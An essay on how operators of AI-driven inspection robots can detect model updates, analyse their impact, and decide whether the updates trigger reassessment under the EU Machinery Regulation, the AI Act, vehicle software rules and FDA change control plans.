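Once a check has flagged a change, the operator will want to know what is running now. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service five simple questions 50 times each, such as to pick a number or a colour from a list. The pattern of answers differs between models, so it works as a fingerprint. For the four models they examined in detail, the test correctly distinguished the claimed model from 15 others more than 99.5% of the time, and a check cost less than five cents. In simulations, the same answers also identified the substitute model. A plant that has gone back to an old version could use this test to confirm that the old version is running. However, changed settings can trigger the alarm even when the model is the same. If the supplier publishes the weights, the operator can instead compare the service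 with an authentic copy on its own computer, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*.

These studies used text, which never passes through the software that crops and compresses photographs, so the plant should send photographs. Sending 20 stored photographs 10 times each night would add 200 requests to the fleet's 11,520 readings, or less than 2%. It makes sense to include several in which the needle sits between two marks, since these probably behave like the tied inputs. They can help detect a change, but they can't be used to judge accuracy because either mark is an acceptable reading.

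### When the service gets worse and the weights don't change

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the quality of its Claude models declined in August and early September 2025. Anthropic attributes the problems users reported entirely to infrastructure bugs.

From 5 August a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more of them to the wrong ones. The error peaked two days later, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Meanwhile, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates program code for the chip. It sometimes made the system discard the most probable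 next token, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A gauge reader that returns a single number can't recover this way. At the plant, an error rate of 0.8% would affect about 92 readings a day, and on about one night in five, none of the 200 requests in a nightly check would reach a faulty server. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. If a robot kept one session open for its whole round, it could get all 240 readings from a faulty server while the other 11 robots worked normally. The nightly check should therefore use the same kind of connection as the robots, and staff should check each robot's results separately.

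Testing a model through one company's cloud is also poor evidence about the same model on another's. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool, but this time the changes were in the product around the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort in March, and that customers who called the models directly were unaffected. A caching bug also made the tool worse. Anthropic says that in April it added an instruction to make answers less wordy, that this and other changes to the instructions together made the code worse, and that it withdrew the instruction four days later. InfoQ (2026) explains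 that Anthropic's staff used different builds from the public, and that its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

The machine builder's inspection software could go wrong if the builder adds a sentence to the model's instructions, even when the supplier hasn't changed the model version. The plant therefore needs a version record from both companies.

### Two established procedures for managing change

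Once the operator knows what changed, it can do an impact analysis, tracing the change to the safety claims it affects and to the evidence behind those claims. Process plant operators and safety engineers have done this for decades.

The US federal rule 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), covers processes that involve more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. Employers must have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must also inform and train the affected staff before the process restarts. According to the guidance attached to the rule, equipment changes include revisions of computer programs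 and changes to alarms, and temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. The procedure should therefore cover even a substitute model that the supplier uses for an afternoon while its main one is overloaded.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A new gasket of the same material, size and pressure rating qualifies, but a new model rarely does. If the specification names the exact version, a new version can't satisfy it. If it requires a certain accuracy on every gauge, the plant has to test the new version to find out whether it qualifies, which is the work the exemption was supposed to save. If it is as loose as "reads analogue gauges", almost any model would qualify, so the specification would provide no protection. The exemption does fit a model file with an identical hash on an identical replacement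 server.

The safety standard IEC 61508 has a stricter modification procedure. It starts with a written request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it could affect. An authorised person must then approve the change, based on an impact analysis, before work starts. If the change affects safety, the engineers must repeat development from the earliest affected stage, with at least the same expertise, tools and planning as in the original project. For software, the standard recommends re-verifying the changed and affected modules and, where the required reliability is higher, revalidating the whole system.

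This procedure formally applies to safety functions, so at the plant it covers the hardwired trip but not an advisory gauge reader. It would also be relevant to a gauge where the model's report is the only warning. But the procedure assumes that engineers can tell which modules a change affects, and a model is effectively a single module because its weights are shared.

Recent work on robots and other machines that run on AI models borrows the same structure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey from July 2026, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular combination of system version, task, machine, environment, authority and evidence. It calls for an impact analysis after each safety-relevant change, including new models, recalibrated sensors, cloud-service changes and new tasks. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, but changes to the machine's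 body, its physical authority, people's exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. A better average benchmark score isn't enough to justify release. This is sensible, but the survey doesn't explain how to tell whether a change to a model is minor.

### The impact analysis at the plant

Suppose the supplier's notice lists new weights, stronger image compression, a reworded standing instruction and a new response format, and warns that some answers will take longer. The plant's engineers could set out the consequences like this:

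| Changed property | Safety claim that relies on it | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The reading is close enough to the true value to compare with the limit | Stored photographs and the manual readings that go with them | Accuracy on every type of gauge |
| Image compression | The model can still make out fine tick marks | Checks of the robot's camera, focus and lighting | Accuracy on the finest scales and at the longest distances |
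| Instruction | The model reads the scale in which the site stores the limit | The list of limits and units | Readings of gauges with two scales |
| Response format | Site software compares the right number with the right limit | Tests of the alarm display itself | A test from photograph to control-room report |
| Response time | A report arrives while staff can still act | Records of how long staff take to respond | Delays with all 12 robots running, and what happens after a timeout |
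| Handling of unreadable dials | A blank reading sends someone to look | The procedure for manual readings | How often the new version leaves a blank and how often it guesses |
| Typical mistakes | Staff recognise an implausible reading | Their general knowledge of the process | A briefing with examples of the new version's mistakes |

Most of the evidence that is still valid after the update concerns things other than the model. The photographs and manual readings are especially valuable because the plant can reuse them for every later version of the model, as long as the gauges and cameras stay the same.

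The last two rows wouldn't appear in a supplier's notice, since nobody sets out to change a model's mistakes. But staff adapt to those mistakes. If the old version always left a blank for a fogged dial, people in the control room will have learned to trust any number they see. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the general problem: people learn when to rely on a system, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without their noticing. The paper proposes setting thresholds in advance and informing each group when a change that matters to its work crosses one, because telling everyone about every change would bury the important ones. A control-room technician needs to know that the new version guesses at fogged dials, but not that the compression setting changed.

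The table doesn't include the hardwired trip. Its existing test results remain fully valid as long as the update hasn't connected it to the model, which someone should confirm on the wiring and network drawings.

The engineers then go through the gauge list. For a cooling-water gauge with an independent flow alarm, they can tolerate some doubt about the new evidence. If the report is the only warning, as it may be for the seal-oil tank, staff should read the gauge by hand until the engineers have all the new evidence.

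### Three classes of change

The analysis is used to decide how much to test. A workable scheme sorts changes by whether they can affect the model's inputs or outputs, rather than by how large the supplier considers them.

| Class | Examples | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The same model file on a replacement server of the same type | Compare hashes or identifiers, repeat the fixed photographs, and send one out-of-limit reading through to the control room |
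| Inspectable | A new timeout; a corrected limit; a response format that ordinary software applies after the model has answered | As above, plus tests of every claim that depends on the changed part |
| Behavioural | New weights, instructions or image preparation; any change that nobody can explain | The full regression suite, tests on the equipment, and a period in which the new version receives live photographs but nobody uses its answers |

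Some changes are easy to misclassify. If the builder changes the response format by instructing the model to write its answer differently, the change is behavioural, because a new instruction can alter the reading as well as the layout. If the model gives a different spread of answers on the fixed photographs after a supposedly identical change, that change is also behavioural until someone finds the cause. Whether any of these changes requires a new formal assessment is a separate legal question.

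The scheme has no class for a minor change to the model itself, because there is good evidence that nobody can establish from a description that such a change is minor. Many suppliers would consider this too strict, since most of their updates are small. But when Gao and her co-authors trained a Llama model on computer code, 42 training steps were enough for their test to detect, more often than not, a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles, which have little to do with code. Anthropic's instruction to be less wordy also looked minor, and the company's own tests didn't show otherwise at first.

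A detectable change needn't be harmful. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of additional training, which would rarely matter to someone reading a gauge. In a comparison of services on programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how far two services' answers differed and how far their accuracy differed (R² = 0.39). A detected change is therefore a reason to test the new version, but not sufficient reason to reject it. The moderate correlation also means that a small statistical difference in answers doesn't guarantee a small difference in accuracy.

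The objection therefore holds for anything that passes through the model. Staff can call a change there "minor" only after testing it, and only for the gauges and conditions they tested. The category still works for changes outside the model, where an engineer can read the code that extracts the number or compare two hashes. The survey's targeted regression tests make sense for those changes but would be risky for a retrained gauge reader.

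This approach requires a lot of testing. Much of it is quick, since a computer can run thousands of stored photographs through both versions overnight, and a version that fails at that point never reaches the robots. The live comparison, however, takes weeks. The plant's 35-day programme would have taken a quarter of the time that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was available.

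## Deciding whether the update requires re-certification

An update can need weeks of testing without requiring a new round of the formal assessment under which the robot went on sale, because lawmakers set a different threshold for reassessment.

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the builder must assess it against the Regulation's health and safety requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Somebody must repeat these steps after a "substantial modification". The old directive gave little guidance on which upgrades counted. Murphy (2026), in *Machine head*, recalls that national bodies, machine builders and safety consultants each judged for themselves. Murphy is an in-house lawyer at the Irish branch of Pilz, an automation company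 that sells machine safety equipment.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The new definition has four conditions, and a change has to meet all of them:

1. Someone changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects the machine's safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
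4. The hazard or risk requires a particular kind of further protection. This is either a guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The word "digital" shows that a software change can qualify. Most model updates will fall outside the definition because of the fourth condition. The Regulation defines a guard as a physical barrier and a protective device as any other device that reduces the risk. A training course, a warning sign or an extra manual reading is neither. Even a new guard doesn't meet the condition if the safety control system can stay as it is. For instance, a plain fence around the robots' charging station sends no signal for a controller to process.

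The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered many more changes. Its test, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, was whether an unforeseen change affected the machine's compliance with the health and safety requirements. The final test is easier to apply because engineers can usually agree on whether a machine needs another scanner, but it misses updates that make a machine worse in ways no added device would fix.

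The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation but hasn't yet published the part on substantial modification. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed four chapters on 5 November. They cover software protection and logs, seat restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The full guide is due by the end of the year and won't be legally binding. Chapters may well continue to appear separately, because draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026) allow for approving them one at a time.

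Until then, operators have to work from the Regulation itself and from industry advice such as FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch brochure that stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation. An operator that decides an update isn't substantial should write down which condition the update fails to meet, and why, because an inspector may ask years later, and saying that the change seemed small will not be a good answer.

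### Three updates at the plant

The table shows how the definition applies to three possible updates that the machine builder didn't plan. Because they are unplanned, all three meet the first two conditions.

| Update | Does it affect the machine's safety? | Does it require protection that changes the safety control system? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new gauge reader, with an independent trip against overpressure | No, the robot moves as before | No | No |
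| A new person-detection model that sometimes misses people who are kneeling | Yes, the robot may walk into someone | Yes, a laser scanner and new logic in the safety controller | Yes |
| A model that the plant newly allows to operate valves | Yes, a wrong command could release chemicals or cut off cooling | Yes if the valves need a new interlock; no if existing safeguards already make every valve position safe | Probably |

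In the person-detection case, suppose the old model reliably stopped the robot for anyone in its path and the builder's risk assessment relied on this. Running the worse new model without adding a scanner would still meet the definition, because the definition depends on whether the increased risk requires the device, even if nobody installs it. A warning to staff wouldn't be enough either, because the Regulation requires a manufacturer to first design hazards out, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the remaining risks. The simplest way to avoid a new assessment is to refuse the update. If the robot already had a scanner that stopped it without the model's help, the worse model would probably not require anything new, and the plant could handle the update through ordinary testing.

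Whether the valve link is a substantial modification depends on the rest of the plant. If the relief valves and the hardwired trip keep people safe whatever the model does, the fourth condition is not met. If opening two particular valves together could mix incompatible chemicals, the plant needs an interlock that blocks the combination, and connecting it will probably change the safety control system. The Regulation also treats a group of machines as machinery in its own right if someone arranges and controls them to work as an integral whole. By linking the robots, the model and the motorised valves, the operator may have built a new machine for its own use, which would make it that machine's manufacturer even if the link is not a substantial modification.

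### When the risk rises and the definition doesn't apply

Updating the gauge reader does not meet the definition, even at the seal-oil tank, where staff may have no other warning and a new version that misreads the gauge puts them in more danger than before. The definition concerns the safety of the modified machine, and the robot is as safe to stand beside as it was. The obvious remedies are an independent level alarm on the tank or manual readings, and neither requires changing the robot's safety controls.

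Employers have duties when the model changes, whether or not the change affects the CE mark. The EU's framework directive on health and safety at work (89/391/EEC) requires them to assess the risks to workers, to adjust their protective measures as circumstances change, which includes a change of model, and to consult workers or their representatives when they plan and introduce new technology. The directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC) adds that employers must provide equipment that is suitable for the work, and it calls for a special inspection by a competent person after certain events, including modification work. That provision was written with physical deterioration in mind, so it is arguable whether a change on a remote server counts, but an inspection costs less than a dispute over whether one was required.

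If the plant holds large enough quantities of dangerous substances, the Seveso III directive on major accidents also applies. Its rules on safety management require a procedure for planning modifications, much like the American rule on management of change. The Machinery Regulation permits national rules that protect people using machines, as long as those rules don't allow modifications that conflict with the Regulation.

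The machine builder also keeps a duty to act if it has reason to believe that a robot it sold no longer conforms. It must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot, and tell the authorities if there is a risk to health or safety. This duty applies whether or not the update counts as a substantial modification. A builder that learns of misreadings at one site therefore has to check whether its robots still meet the requirements, even if the update was too small to need a new assessment.

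### Who becomes the manufacturer

Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation treats whoever carries out a substantial modification as the manufacturer. That person or company must assess the machine, prepare technical documentation and keep it for at least 10 years, and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine conforms. The exemption for private individuals who modify a machine for their own use doesn't cover a chemical plant.

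Murphy describes these duties as covering only the modification, and other parts to the extent that it affects their safety. But the article itself limits the duties to the affected machine only when that machine is part of a larger assembly. It contains no such limit for a single robot, so an operator that modifies one should assume it is responsible for the whole robot. Murphy also warns that several companies may each modify a complicated machine, and that separating their responsibilities will be hard.

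Authorities can request source code or programming logic from a manufacturer if they need it to check compliance. An operator that became the manufacturer of a robot running a closed, hosted model would have little of this to give them.

Article 17 sets a lower threshold for importers and distributors. They become manufacturers if they modify a machine so that compliance "might be affected", which is close to the test in the 2021 proposal. An integrator that also resells the robots could therefore become the manufacturer by installing an update that wouldn't make an operator one. The Regulation doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that a distributor's change can reach many customers at once.

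The new manufacturer can usually carry out the assessment itself. But if the machine is in the Regulation's highest-risk group, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by the state) must take part. This group includes safety components and embedded systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) takes this to mean any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function, and Murphy reads it similarly. The wording seems narrower. A person detector with fixed weights learned its behaviour during training but doesn't evolve on the machine, and replacing it every few months doesn't obviously make it "self-evolving". The guide's unfinished chapter on AI safety functions ought to settle this. A builder that can't wait should ask a notified body for a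 written opinion, because wrongly skipping the independent assessment would leave the machine without a valid CE mark.

If a notified body does have to take part, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) advise that it assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. A type-examination certificate, which confirms that a sample design meets the requirements, lasts at most five years. If Google kept replacing its model as quickly as it replaced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 1.6, the model would go through 8 to 13 versions in that time. The builder must inform the notified body of any change to the approved design, including a model swap, that may affect conformity, and obtain an addition to the certificate. This applies to the builder's own planned updates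 too, even though planning an update in advance keeps it outside the definition of substantial modification.

### When the supplier changes a hosted model

Article 18 applies to the person who carries out the modification, and with a hosted model it isn't clear who that is. Suppose the robots use a model on the supplier's servers to detect people. The supplier replaces it with a version so bad at detecting kneeling people that the robots need scanners. The operator has done nothing, and the machine builder hasn't changed any code. I think the law can be read in several ways in this case, and some readings are much better than others.

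It makes sense to treat the model as part of the machine wherever it runs, at least when it performs a safety function. If a model running elsewhere didn't count as part of the machine, one could argue that the supplier's update hadn't modified the machine. But the builder would then have sold a robot whose protection for people was not part of the product it assessed.

A reasonable reading is that a manufacturer has foreseen a change only if its risk assessment covers that change, which is the basis for approving planned updates in advance. Under this reading, the builder can't call a change foreseen just because suppliers are known to update hosted models. If that were enough, every update would count as foreseen and the condition would have no effect. If the builder did assess the change, it remains responsible for it under its original declaration.

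The supplier best fits a literal reading of "carries out" the modification, since its engineers replaced the model. But it may not know that its model runs in a walking robot, and Article 18 would require it to declare the conformity of a machine it has never seen. The operator is an even weaker candidate, because it doesn't modify a robot by continuing to use it or by giving written approval for an update that another company installs. An operator does carry out the change itself if it downloads a new open model to its own server and connects it to the robots.

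That leaves the builder, and the Regulation's design requirements offer a good argument for holding it responsible. A machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where this could lead to a hazardous situation, and errors in the control system's logic must not lead to one either. A robot whose person detection can change without anyone's consent arguably failed these requirements on the day it was sold. On this view, the builder's mistake was to connect a safety function to a model without fixing the model's version, and it matters less who made the later modification. Neither the courts nor the Commission has confirmed this reading, so the companies should name the party responsible for each kind of update in their contract. The contract won't bind the authorities, but it will at least ensure that someone does the assessment.

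### Records the machine must keep

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets three requirements that help with updates. A machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and make this information easily accessible at all times. It must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any modification of the software or its configuration. It must also be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and keep this log for five years after each upload. For systems with self-evolving behaviour, the machine must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

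Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that the evidence has to cover authorised interventions as well as unauthorised ones. For example, if the builder changes the robot's person-detection settings, the robot should keep a record of the change.

The wording fits hosted models badly because it refers to software "installed on" the machine and to versions that someone has "uploaded". A supplier that replaces a model on its own server installs and uploads nothing on the robot, so the robot's log could be complete and still not show the change. The five-year log also exists only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the operator has no right to it under this provision. The plant therefore still has to store the supplier's version identifiers itself.

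Industry groups have tried to delay these duties. In January, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the duties were unclear, that the relevant standards would arrive too late, and that the duties should start at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act in December 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had already opposed a postponement in November 2025, according to IBF Solutions. The Regulation's consolidated text of 29 May 2026 keeps the original start date of 20 January 2027. The industry groups are right to be concerned about the standards, since iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists the main one, prEN 50742, as a draft, but a builder can record a version number and a date without a standard.

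### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

Until the European Union's Digital Omnibus changed the rules this summer, a machine with an AI safety component was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission is now due to set AI requirements for machinery by 2 August 2028 through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by the legislators.

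The legislators wanted to avoid overlapping assessments. For example, the manufacturer of a vision system that detects people could have faced one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

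The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in Social Europe that the move leaves AI in machinery without equivalent rules for two years, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of why. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards, but the ETUC objects that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

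The unions are right about standards, but the move didn't really cause the two-year gap. The same omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then even if it had stayed under those rules. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation still addresses AI through its rules on learning systems, logs and notified bodies, though it has nothing comparable to the AI Act on training data or quality management.

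Updates present a more lasting gap, because the omnibus's list of AI Act provisions that the delegated acts must reflect omits the rule requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The AI Act defines that term more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Unless the Commission goes beyond that list, a model update that makes a machine's person detection less accurate will need a new assessment only if the machine needs new protection. Under the AI Act, the loss of accuracy could have been enough. Removing the overlap relieved machine builders of a real burden, but it also removed the stricter of the two tests, which the legislators' stated reason did not require.

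The notified bodies' guidance from May entitles them to check whether safety systems that learn meet the AI Act's requirements, but its wording comes from an article that has not applied to machinery since July.

### The AI Act's definition for critical infrastructure

The broader definition still matters for some sites because the AI Act also lists high-risk uses directly, whatever product the AI is in. One such use is as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A waterworks with the same robots could therefore be covered, though a chemical plant isn't covered merely because it is dangerous. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027.

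Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition has no condition about guards or scanners. Suppose an update makes the waterworks' gauge reader misread dials with two scales so often that its accuracy falls below the declared figure. The system no longer meets the accuracy requirement, so the update is a substantial modification and the provider must assess the system again. Letting the same model operate valves would also qualify, because it changes the intended purpose. For this category of system, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body.

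All this applies only if the gauge reader is a safety component. One of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. The omnibus has since rewritten the definition, so a component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under a new recital, the provider determines the purpose, and systems intended solely to assist users or improve efficiency don't perform a safety function. A supplier could therefore describe its gauge reader as a convenience. If the waterworks relied on it to prevent a burst main, it should still qualify because its failure would endanger people or property, but the operator would need to be ready to argue this.

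A system that entered service before 2 December 2027 stays outside these rules until its design changes significantly. A recital to the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If a waterworks installs robots in 2026, one model update in 2028 could therefore bring the gauge reader under the full set of high-risk rules. The waterworks should check whether the update is a significant change before accepting it, because the supplier may not be ready to comply.

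### Vehicle software and named versions

Road vehicle regulators have a more developed procedure. UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing software updates. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The carmaker can assign an identification number to the software for an approved function, such as braking, and an inspector can read that number from the vehicle.

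Before each update, the carmaker must work out whether it affects any approved function, whether it adds or enables functions that weren't there at approval, and whether it affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. If the update affects the approval, the authority decides whether to extend the existing approval or require a new one. The vehicle must also be able to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway.

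The regulation doesn't cover inspection robots, but it is a useful model for a machine builder because it separates approval of a company's update process from approval of each relevant update. Under the Machinery Regulation, by contrast, whoever modifies the machine usually decides alone whether the change is substantial, and no authority sees the decision unless it asks. That is quicker, but it leaves the judgement to a company that would have to pay for any new assessment.

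Functional-safety certificates are even stricter about versions. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Under IEC 61508, the certificate for a safety controller or laser scanner typically specifies the hardware and software versions it covers, or refers to a list of versions the certifier has released. Any other software version is uncertified, even if it is better and no one has shown that it creates a new hazard.

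The operator can therefore make a simple check, separate from the legal definition, by comparing every version number on the certificate with what is running. At the chemical plant, the gauge reader's update changes nothing on the certificates for the trip, so they remain valid. If the builder had obtained a certificate for a person detector that included a neural network, new weights would put the detector outside the certificate until the certifier had reviewed them. A hosted model without a pinned version can't have a meaningful certificate of this kind, because there is no fixed version to certify.

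### What the standards say so far

Engineers still have no settled standard for using AI in a safety function. ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, in 2024, but it describes methods and imposes no requirements. It sorts AI by how it relates to a safety function. The least hazardous category covers systems that can't affect the function because engineers have separated them from it. The gauge reader fits that category with respect to the hardwired trip, but not at the seal-oil tank.

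Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. The three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, and all were still drafts in 2025. A builder can learn from a draft but should check each part's status in ISO's catalogue before citing it as evidence of safety. Publication wouldn't by itself give a machine a presumption of conformity with EU law. That presumption comes from European harmonised standards that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal, and EUROGIP noted in August that none existed yet for AI under the Machinery Regulation.

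ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It covers robot arms, including those on mobile platforms, so it doesn't apply to a walking robot that only takes photographs. It is relevant when a model plans or controls an arm's movements. Under its second part, the assessment covers the whole application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, task and surroundings. An update that gives the arm a new task or a new way of approaching people therefore calls for a review of the risk assessment, even if the arm itself is unchanged.

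The standard has also long called for safety settings, such as limits on speed and reach, to have an identifier like a checksum, so that staff can see whether anyone has altered them. After a model update, staff should confirm that the checksum is unchanged. A match shows that the limits are the same, but the new model may behave differently within them. For example, an arm that used to stay a metre from the edge of its permitted area might now work right up to the edge, where someone usually stands.

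## Getting future updates approved in advance

A machine whose model changes every few months could spend much of its time awaiting reassessment. A regulator or other assessor can instead approve a range of future changes once, along with the method for checking them. The manufacturer can then make changes without further approval, provided they stay within the range and pass the checks. The FDA has developed this idea furthest, for medical devices that use AI, and calls the approved document a predetermined change control plan.

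### How the FDA's plans work

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has waived this requirement for changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorised. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

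- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out step by step how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

The 2024 version covered both changes made by people and changes the software makes automatically as it learns. It also called for test data that had not been used to train the model, generally from different sites. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes new inputs and compatibility with other equipment as changes a plan can include, though the FDA decides case by case.

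According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), changes in the plan must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer must submit a new application for any change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria. An FDA official complained that some companies "shoot for the moon" and try to alter what the device is for, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, covered by MedTech Dive, also asked for "a few, specific modifications" rather than a list of everything a company might one day do.

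Few manufacturers have used this option. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers call this a missed opportunity and say they don't know what is holding companies back. The percentage is hard to interpret because the makers of some of the other 751 devices may never have intended to change their models.

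### An update to a lung scan reader

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. The team includes IMVARIA staff.

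The old version used only the scan. The new version combines the old one with a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system falls back to the old version, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

The plan required the new version to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and more than 80% specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The company also had to show that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points from the old version's. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so the update passed, although the differences were too small to prove an improvement.

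The versions disagreed about only 10 patients. The published figures imply that the new version was right about eight of them and the old version about two. They also imply that the new version found four patients with the disease whom the old version had missed, but missed one whom the old version had found. A plan with a 10-point margin allows this, which may be reasonable for a tool that assists a doctor. But a chemical plant that used the same margin could accept an update that no longer read the gauge most important to safety.

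Reusing the same patients made the test cheap and the comparison precise. It also makes the result weak evidence of how the product would perform on patients at other hospitals, and the researchers acknowledge that this was not an independent external validation. A company that tests version after version on the same cases also risks gradually fitting its product to them.

### What EU law accepts as planned

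Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a similar but much less detailed provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that the article doesn't specify how detailed the description of the changes has to be.

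A gauge reader with fixed weights doesn't "continue to learn" in the AI Act's sense. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains the phrase as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The gauge reader changes only when the supplier's engineers replace one finished model with another. Its provider can instead rely on the Act's general definition of substantial modification, which already excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

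CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of recruitment software whose vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, significantly affecting accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. Providers can therefore either do more work before the sale to cover many later updates, or assess a narrow system and return to the assessor more often.

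None of this applies directly to machinery, because the European Union's omnibus did not leave Article 43 in force for machines. A waterworks could use Article 43 from December 2027 if its gauge reader counts as a safety component. The builder of the plant's robots can rely only on the phrase "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" in the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification.

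### Is an announcement enough?

If the builder writes in the manual that the model supplier will replace the model several times a year, one can reasonably argue that every replacement is foreseen. Unlike the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to foresee the change in an assessment, and a court might hesitate to add a condition that the legislators left out. CERRE, the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, also warns that defining substantial modification too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. It would exclude routine updates from the definition.

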